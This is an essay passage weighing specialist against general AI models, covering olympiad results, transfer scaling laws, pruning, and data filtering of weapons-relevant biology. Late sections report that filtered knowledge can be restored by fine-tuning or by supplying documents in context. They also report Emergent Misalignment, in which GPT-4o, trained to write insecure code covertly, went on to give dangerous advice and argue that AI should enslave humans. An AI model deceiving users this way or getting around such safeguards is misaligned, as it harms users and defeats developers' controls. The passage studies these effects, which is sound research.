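| 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra with two mathematics specialists | mixed | 30 of 42, gold |
| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 | language model | 42 of 42, gold |
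| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | general | all 6 problems, graded unofficially |

The Nemotron entry is the best-documented recent attempt to specialise. Moshkov and colleagues made two copies of the large general Nemotron and trained one by SFT on proofs and reviews of proofs and the other by RL on proof problems. At the contest, the general model and both specialists wrote 384 proofs for each problem in the first round. The two specialists then judged each proof 16 times. If no proof passed every judgment, all three models revised the best ones using the criticisms. The system got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two.

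Moshkov and colleagues included the general model because the models solved different problems. In development tests, a second model solved problems that the first couldn't, while doubling the first model's attempts helped little. The specialists therefore hadn't fully replaced the general model they came from. The models also overestimated their final score, at about 32, because they gave credit for proofs on the two hardest problems that the official graders mostly rejected.

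As in programming, the procedure around a model can affect the result as much as the model's training. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* found that the same general model, GLM-5.2, averaged 20.7 points in its developer's own coding agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn. That difference is almost as large as the gap between the Nemotron system's score and a perfect one, so we can't attribute the Nemotron system's lower score to its narrower training.

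General models now use the specialists' tools too. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each solved Lean versions of all six 2026 problems. On Lean-Eval, a separate set of 304 problems, the paper's workflow raised the number GPT-5.6 solved from 112 to 251. A general model can now combine formal checking with what it learned from ordinary mathematical writing, so formal verification no longer requires a separate system built only for proofs.

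The olympiad has become too easy to separate the best systems. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes an unofficial test in which the investor Deedy Das gave the 2026 problems to four systems. Kimi K3, one model each from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a system from the mathematics company Axiom Math all scored a perfect 42. Their tie doesn't show whether the specialist is better or worse than the generalists at harder mathematics.

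### Where specialists still lead

In September 2026, Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that Google DeepMind's weather model had predicted storms' paths more accurately than every other publicly available model so far that hurricane season, in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific. It had also beaten the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), the model's forecasts can give an extra day of warning.

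DeepMind's model did well again in October. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first predicted Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle. The storm came ashore near Destin, Florida. One storm is weak evidence, but this result agrees with those for the season.

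All these comparisons are with other weather forecasts, so they don't show how a general language model would do if trained on the same data. The specialist's lead most likely comes from its data and input format. A forecasting model learns from decades of measurements of temperature, wind and pressure across the globe, arranged as numbers on a grid. Very little of that information is in the books and web pages that language models are trained on, and a language model would need an enormous number of tokens to process a single snapshot of the atmosphere.

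But specialization alone doesn't make a forecast good. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, emphasises how much AI weather models differ. DeepMind's model is also less specialized than a hurricane predictor could be, because it belongs to the WeatherNext family, which forecasts the weather in general. Storms follow the same physics as the winds around them, so learning about ordinary weather probably helps a model predict hurricanes, much as learning to climb and crawl made the robots better at walking.

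In chess, the specialist's advantage comes mainly from search. An engine can examine millions of positions before it moves, using a small, fast network or formula to evaluate each one. A language model can't examine nearly as many because it needs a long calculation for every token. The engine can also generate as much training data as its developers want by playing against itself. A general model with access to a chess engine could use the engine to choose its moves, but the chess skill would still be in the engine.

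Protein structure prediction uses yet another input format. A specialist such as AlphaFold takes a chain of amino acids and predicts where each atom sits in space. It learns from structures measured in laboratories and from comparisons between related proteins. Its network is designed to handle distances and angles, which ordinary text rarely describes in detail.

In all three domains, the specialists' lead could plausibly come from differences in training data rather than interference. A general model that was never trained on the relevant data would forecast hurricanes badly even if none of its skills interfered with one another.

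### When a broad start stops paying

A developer with a narrow goal can train a new model on the target data alone or start from one already trained on a broad range of other data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, tested both options for models that predict Python code. Some models started from random weights, while others were first pretrained on ordinary text, including books and web pages. They then trained both kinds on different amounts of Python and compared models of the same size.

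They measured the benefit of pretraining in units of data. Let D_F be the amount of Python used for fine-tuning. The effective data transferred, D_T, is the additional Python that a model trained from scratch would have needed to reach the same loss. When Python was scarce, the results fitted

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β,

where N is the number of parameters. For pretraining on text, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. In one example, a model with 40 million parameters trained on 300,000 characters of Python. Pretraining on text was worth about 1,000 times as much Python as that.

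The benefit shrinks quickly as the target data grow. Dividing both sides by D_F gives the multiplier

D_T / D_F = k · N^β / D_F^(1 − α).

Ten times as much Python data makes the multiplier about 6.6 times smaller, while a model ten times as large makes it about 2.4 times larger. Broad pretraining therefore helps most when a large model has little data in its target domain, and least when a small model has a lot.

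Pretraining made small models worse when there was enough Python to train on. With more than 100 million characters, models with about 1 million parameters reached a lower loss if they were trained from scratch. The pretrained models didn't catch up even with 10 or 100 times the data a model of their size needed to get within about 1% of its best loss. Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification" because the pretrained weights seem to no longer adapt well to new data.

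This negative transfer came from the weights that training started from. Interference doesn't explain it, because the text was no longer in the training mix, and neither does forgetting, because the models did worse on the new task, not on an old one.

Hernandez and colleagues didn't search thoroughly for the best fine-tuning settings, and they acknowledge that better ones might have fixed the problem. They also warn that large models might behave differently.

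Longpre and colleagues later found a similar crossover in models with 2 billion parameters, about 2,000 times as large. They trained some models from scratch on a single language. Others started from a model trained on 420 languages and continued on that one language alone. The models with the multilingual start had lower loss at first, but those trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

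According to the paper's appendix, the multilingual model had already trained on 1 trillion tokens. (The main text gives 1 billion, probably a misprint, because such a short start is unlikely to have produced a lead that lasted more than 100 billion tokens.) Most of the languages tested each made up about 1.4% of those tokens, or 14 billion. When the curves crossed, the model with the multilingual start had therefore trained on more text in the target language than the other model, and on far more text overall, so a lack of target-language text can't explain why it fell behind.

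Longpre and colleagues offer no clear hypothesis for the crossover. It may be due to ossification, or the training settings may have suited a new model better than an existing one, since they used the same settings for both and only restarted the learning-rate schedule. The second explanation would also apply to the Python experiments. Neither study rules out that a model with broad initial training would keep its lead for longer if its later training were well tuned.

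Like the NitroGen test, the comparison leaves out the training that produced the multilingual model. For a developer who had to train that model first, its trillion tokens would count too, and training on one language from scratch would become the better choice much sooner.

### How much data is enough?

The larger the models, the longer it takes one trained from scratch to overtake one with a multilingual start. Longpre and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach this crossover grows as N^1.65, where N is the number of parameters. Compute is about 6 × N × D, where D is the number of training tokens, so the data needed grow as N^0.65. The paper gives two values for the constant in the N^1.65 formula, and only the smaller one agrees with the measured crossovers.

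| Parameters | Tokens before training from scratch is better |
|---|---|
| 2 billion | about 210 billion |
| 8 billion | about 510 billion |
| 70 billion (beyond the sizes tested) | about 2.1 trillion |

Most languages have far less text than this. Longpre and colleagues' collection has only 7.9 billion tokens of Hindi, so a model with 2 billion parameters would have to repeat them about 26 times to reach 210 billion. The formula doesn't account for the diminishing value of repeated text, so in practice a model trained only on Hindi might never overtake one that started from multilingual training.

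A developer who wants a model of a rare disease, or of one country's tax law, would face the same problem. There is too little text on such subjects to replace broad pretraining, which the Python results suggest is worth many times the data the developer has. Weather records, large code collections and games that a program can play against itself are much better suited to training from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues give Go as an example of a task with a perfect simulator, and note that AlphaZero played 140 million games of it.

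*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) suggests a way to estimate in advance which case applies. It defines the transfer gap as roughly the most that unlimited pretraining data could help with a task. A developer can fit a scaling law to a set of training runs to estimate whether collecting more task data would help more than further general pretraining.

The type of broad training also matters. When Hernandez and colleagues replaced half the pretraining text with code in other programming languages, pretraining was worth about ten times as much Python data as before. They had expected a larger gain, and concluded that training on Python itself is much better when enough is available. A developer with ample data in the target domain therefore has good reason to spend most of the training on it, whether or not the model starts from scratch.

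The crossover doesn't show that a narrow system can do without general knowledge. English training data still covers medicine, law, cooking and physics, so Longpre and colleagues showed only that a model can do without other languages. The Python models are narrower, but the researchers measured only how well they predict code, not whether they could write a program to solve a problem described in English.

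This difference helps explain how developers build specialists today. OpenAI's o1-ioi and the Nemotron specialists in programming and mathematics all began as general language models, as did the specialists that developers later merge into one model. Their tasks are given as written instructions, which take broad knowledge of language to understand. Weather models and chess engines don't need to process written instructions, so with enough data of their own they can learn their domains from scratch. Nothing in these experiments suggests that training them on language first would improve their forecasts or play.

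## Can a capable system be kept narrow on purpose?

Developers can keep a subject out of a large model by removing it from the training data, and in experiments so far this has done little harm to the model's other abilities. Cutting a general model down to one skill after training is harder, because skills share parts of the network. Some narrow skills are also very hard to learn without the simpler skills they build on. A system that stays narrow can still be powerful and pursue goals.

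### Narrowness, strength and agency

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) describes AI systems by their autonomy (how independently they act), generality (the range of tasks they can handle) and intelligence (how well they do cognitive tasks). A system can be high on one of these and low on the others.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | high | low | high at driving |
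| Virology expert that only answers questions | low | low | high in virology |
| Personal assistant of limited ability | high | high | limited |
| Very capable general model that only gives advice | low | high | high |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | high | high | high |

A Go program is narrow and plays better than any human. It also has a goal, because it is trained to win and chooses its moves accordingly. It is harmless mainly because its moves affect only a Go board. A system just as narrow and focused on its goal could do a lot of damage in financial trading or breaking into computers. Domains can also be dangerous when the system takes no actions itself. Aguirre suggests stricter regulation for an expert virology system even if it is narrow and passive.

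A narrow training task doesn't guarantee a narrow system. Aguirre notes that predicting the next word well requires so many abilities that language models end up surprisingly general.

Aguirre wants governments to prevent the development of systems that score high on all three properties, at least until people know how to control them. The proposals include caps on computing power and strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if they were not negligent. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

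This plan depends partly on a premise about transfer. Aguirre defines narrow AI as AI that cannot transfer what it learns to new tasks, and claims that developers could probably train a narrow system to beat humans at nearly any discrete, well-defined task, given a way to score it. If so, society could get many of the benefits of AI without general, autonomous systems. The claim fits Go and chess well, but it is less convincing for work that is hard to score, such as running a school, or for tasks with little data. The plan could still work if the claim is wrong, though, because the "Tool AI" that Aguirre recommends may combine narrow systems with general-purpose ones as long as people stay in control.

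### Separate services or one general learner?

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI could become superhuman at every kind of task without any single system doing everything. Each system would provide a service, such as translation or engineering design, and some services would develop new ones. Drexler pictures the services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks. A request goes to the nearest tile, and if no tile covers the task, a development service adapts or builds a system that does.

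The argument assumes that many bodies of knowledge are largely unrelated. People learn organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations separately, and Drexler sees little benefit in merging the daily work of these fields. Extending one system to all human knowledge should therefore bring diminishing returns. Where tasks overlap, many larger systems can use the same service, which Drexler regards as a form of transfer learning.

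Drexler also cites a translation network whose thousands of experts came to specialise in different aspects of grammar and meaning without being assigned to them. Because these experts were parts of one network and trained together, they are good evidence that a large system can benefit from dividing its work internally, but much weaker evidence for building separate systems.

In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), Richard Ngo doubts that separate training will be enough. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task, much as engineers had to find a separate way of applying electricity to each job. In the generalisation-based approach, a system draws on earlier experience to handle new tasks with little or no specific training. Ngo's examples of this include GPT-3, a language model that could do many tasks after learning only to predict text, and humans, whose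 brains evolved long before anyone did advanced mathematics.

Ngo accepts that task-based training can work well where there is plenty of data, but doubts that it could produce an AI chief executive. Running a company draws on many skills, and the results of a decision can take years to appear, so there are few examples to learn from. A system would have to learn the skills on other tasks and transfer them. Ngo's argument therefore assumes that some cognitive skills are general enough to be useful on tasks very different from those on which a system learned them.

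Drexler argues that coordinating specialists in an organisation takes knowledge that overlaps only a little with theirs. A chief executive, for example, doesn't do the chemistry or the accounting. If so, the coordinating service could itself be fairly narrow. But developers would still have to train it, and examples of good coordination are as scarce as examples of good management.

The development of language models since 2019 has mostly supported Ngo's view. Drexler described separate networks for recognising faces, playing Go and translating, whereas many of today's services start from the same few general models. The evidence on pretraining is more evenly split. Broad pretraining greatly helped models that had little Python to learn from, as Ngo would expect, but it harmed small models that had plenty of Python.

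Drexler's position also leaves room for broad training, because it restricts what a system does more than what it knows. Drexler expects a translation service to benefit from deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, and sees no reason why this knowledge should lead it to do anything except translate. In practice, though, a developer would probably build that service from a general language model. Only the service would be narrow, and anyone with access to the model's weights could use the model for something else.

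In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) identify a deeper question behind this dispute, which is where a general model's abilities come from. If they come from many circuits, each suited to a particular task, developers should be able to move the relevant circuits into a small specialist model. But if they come from a single general algorithm, a narrow system may never be as strong as a general one.

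### Skills that build on simpler ones

Michaud and colleagues tested whether a narrow skill can require broader training. They used parity, which is whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Each input had 64 bits, plus four control bits that determined which of the 64 to use. If only one control bit was on, the answer was the parity of its set of four bits. If all four were on, the answer was the parity of all 16 bits in the four sets.

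Of 40 networks trained on the 16-bit task alone, none learned it within 2 billion examples. When the 16-bit task made up only a fifth of the examples and the four smaller tasks made up the rest in equal shares, 27 of 40 networks learned it within the same limit, most of them after only about 200 million examples. The smaller tasks therefore helped even at equal total training, the comparison that usually favours a specialist.

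The 16-bit task is so hard because finding only some of the relevant bits doesn't help. A network that has found 15 of the 16 can still do no better than guess, since the missing bit reverses the answer half the time. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the successful networks first learned the four small tasks and then combined their answers, which is like computing the parity of only four bits. Networks with one hidden layer instead of two, which are less able to compute in stages, learned more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded.

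Here, a specialist trained only on its target task clearly fails. However, Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad range of text. The extra training was also not very broad, since it covered only the four parts of the target skill. By analogy, the experiment gives the developer of a mathematics model a reason to include arithmetic, but not French. But in practice, nobody has a full list of the simpler skills needed to write a good program or design a drug, so training on everything may be the easiest way to make sure that none is missing.

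### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

If broad training is necessary, a developer could train a general model first and narrow it afterwards. One method is pruning, which removes parts of a network, such as neurons. Michaud and colleagues gave each neuron the score

score = |loss with the neuron − loss without it|,

measured on the task they wanted to keep, and removed the neurons with the lowest scores first.

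In one experiment, researchers pruned networks that had learned two separate groups of parity tasks, aiming to keep the combined task from one group and remove the combined task from the other. Pruning quickly damaged the skill they wanted to keep, but another 1,000 training steps on that skill restored it in moderately pruned networks. However, a little training could often restore some of the unwanted skill too. The amount of overlap between the skills varied a lot among networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and pruning did remove the unwanted skill in some of them.

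A second method worked better. Before pruning, Michaud and colleagues trained the network further on the wanted task while adding a penalty to the loss,

R = Σ_g √(Σ_i θ_i²),

where g runs over the neurons and θ_i are the weights attached to each one. A neuron with weights of 3 and 4 adds √(9 + 16) = 5 to the penalty. The pull towards zero stays equally strong as a neuron's weights shrink, so neurons that the wanted task doesn't need tend to disappear altogether. After 10,000 steps of this training, the researchers could prune the network much further, and they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

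These were tiny networks with artificial tasks. Michaud and colleagues also compared ways of making small specialist networks for two more realistic tasks. The first was to recognise only even handwritten digits, with at least 97% accuracy. For a given network size, pruning a general digit classifier took less data than training a small network from scratch or distilling one from the general classifier. Of the three methods, only pruning could reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

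For the second task, predicting Python code, Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama 3.2 1B, a small general language model, and trained what remained on Python. For a given size and amount of Python data, the pruned models did much better than models trained from scratch or distilled from a larger Llama. Pruning is useful to a developer who already has a general model, but the comparison does not count Llama's original training.

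It also doesn't show that the result was narrow. The researchers tested the pruned models only on Python, so the models may have kept many other skills. After some further training, removing neurons at random worked about as well as choosing them carefully. If Llama had separate neurons for Python, the researchers should have been able to use the scores to find and keep them. The relevant features are probably spread across much of the network, although Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated pruning method might separate them better.

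### Leaving a subject out of the training data

Another approach is to stop a model from learning the unwanted subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on this subject. The stronger of their two filters removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list of key terms. This discarded 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The other filter added a small classifier that restored some harmless documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

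O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew with multiple-choice questions on related but less dangerous biology. A model can get 46% of these questions right without knowing any biology, by always choosing the longest answer. The researchers therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and they showed no apparent loss on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology.

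The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, with a little of the remaining text repeated to replace the removed documents. So the removed text can't have helped with other subjects much more than the same amount of ordinary text. This fits Drexler's view that many bodies of knowledge depend little on one another. But the models were weak by current standards, and broad benchmarks could miss smaller losses in neighbouring subjects.

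Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made filtering more precise by working on individual tokens rather than whole documents. An article on indoor farming might mention food poisoning in a single sentence, and a document-level filter has to keep or remove the whole article. Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier to mark the tokens to filter. In one version of their method, the model could read the marked tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, they also replaced the marked tokens with a placeholder.

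One study used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove medical ability from models while preserving the closely related subject of biology. The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering individual tokens from the training data harmed biology less than filtering whole documents. The largest token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Their biology scores fell slightly, and their scores in other subjects didn't noticeably change. On open-ended health questions, an AI judge rated their answers correct far less often than the unfiltered model's. The paper gives the difference as a factor of 10 in one place and up to 20 in another.

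To measure how the effect changes with size, Rathi and Radford calculated

slowdown = (compute used by the filtered model) / (compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss).

The slowdown grew with model size. In the largest models it was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token replacement. Training compute in such experiments grows roughly with the square of model size, so a 7,000-fold slowdown means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token replacement predicts medical text about as well as a 21-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered data.

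The exact figure of 7,000 is uncertain. By the same rule, the smallest model used about 1/870 of the largest one's compute, so the figure is probably an extrapolation beyond the unfiltered models that Rathi and Radford trained. They acknowledge that loss on medical text also exaggerates the effect, because their method directly stops the model from learning to predict such text. The exam results are better evidence that the models lacked medical ability, but they cover only the largest size.

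Rathi and Radford found that even a few wrong labels from the classifier made filtering much less effective. Developers can compensate by removing anything that looks remotely medical, but more aggressive filters made the models worse at everything. Discarding text may do more harm when developers are running out of it. Mohri (2026) argues in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that, with enough compute, a model can do best with no filter. Mohri studied filters that remove low-quality text rather than a subject, so the result doesn't show that removing medicine would harm a model, but it gives developers a reason to be reluctant to discard data.

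A model trained without medical data is also still a general model, because these experiments removed one subject and kept nearly everything else. Building a narrow system would mean removing nearly everything except one subject. Developers could filter out many more subjects, but the parity experiment suggests that at some point they would remove something the remaining skills need. Neither filtering project tested where that point lies.

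### How easily a missing subject returns

A skill should be harder to restore in a filtered model than in one that has only stopped using it, because the filtered model never learned most of the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models on the missing biology for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning much better than models that had learned the subject and then been trained to suppress it. Earlier suppression methods had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text undid the suppression, but it didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

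Still, 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of what the models had trained on, and someone who can run 10,000 steps can probably run more. O'Brien and colleagues think getting suitable text would be harder. The organisers of the biology test and its companion datasets reported spending more than $200,000 on them, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. This difficulty protects better against people without much expertise than against a government.

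Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. To bring their largest model's medical loss back to normal, they needed 13 times as much medical text after replacing tokens as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. Larger models had a wider gap in medical ability, but for every method they needed less retraining to close it, as a share of their original training.

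A user may not need to retrain a model to get answers on the filtered subject. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models the summary of a relevant biology paper along with each question, and the models then answered well. The models could still read a scientific text and use it, so a model with a search tool could get around much of the filtering. Training that suppressed the subject prevented this, and the two defences worked better together. But no combination withstood fine-tuning the model and then supplying the text with each question.

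This problem could grow as general models improve, because a model that is better at learning new tasks from little information is less limited by gaps in its training. Ngo expects this same ability to make general systems outcompete narrow ones. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that the benefit of filtering eventually reverses, since a capable enough model might learn a subject from a few examples that the filter missed or from documents supplied by a user. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, so their results can't show whether this happens in models hundreds of times larger.

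A developer can teach a filtered model to decline questions on the missing subject. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford think the placeholder model learned to separate familiar from unfamiliar text. That distinction is fairly coarse, and filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease.

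### When narrow training changes general conduct

The filtering experiments targeted knowledge, which O'Brien and colleagues suspect is easier to remove than behavioural tendencies. Precise scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, but a model can pick up rudeness, or willingness to help with a harmful request, from almost any kind of text. This may be why earlier attempts to make models safer by filtering out toxic text had mixed results. Some filtered models were easier to provoke into bad behaviour, perhaps because they had learned less about what to avoid.

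Training a model on one narrow task can also change how it behaves in the rest of what it does. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's general model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with a security flaw and didn't tell the user. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to programming, the model sometimes gave dangerous advice or argued that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims or values, while the original model gave no such answers.

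When the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model trained on the same code did not become misaligned elsewhere. Learning to write insecure code was therefore not enough to cause the broader misalignment. A plausible explanation is that the original training data taught the model to act like someone who deceives users, a tendency that was not tied to programming.

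Interference between tasks does not guarantee that the effects of training stay within one domain. The shared parameters that let tasks interfere also let a change made for one task alter a model's behaviour in many others. A developer who fine-tunes a general model into a coding specialist needs to test how it behaves outside coding, even if nobody plans to use it there. A weather model trained from scratch on atmospheric data has much less of this risk, because it never learned to give advice or hold a conversation.
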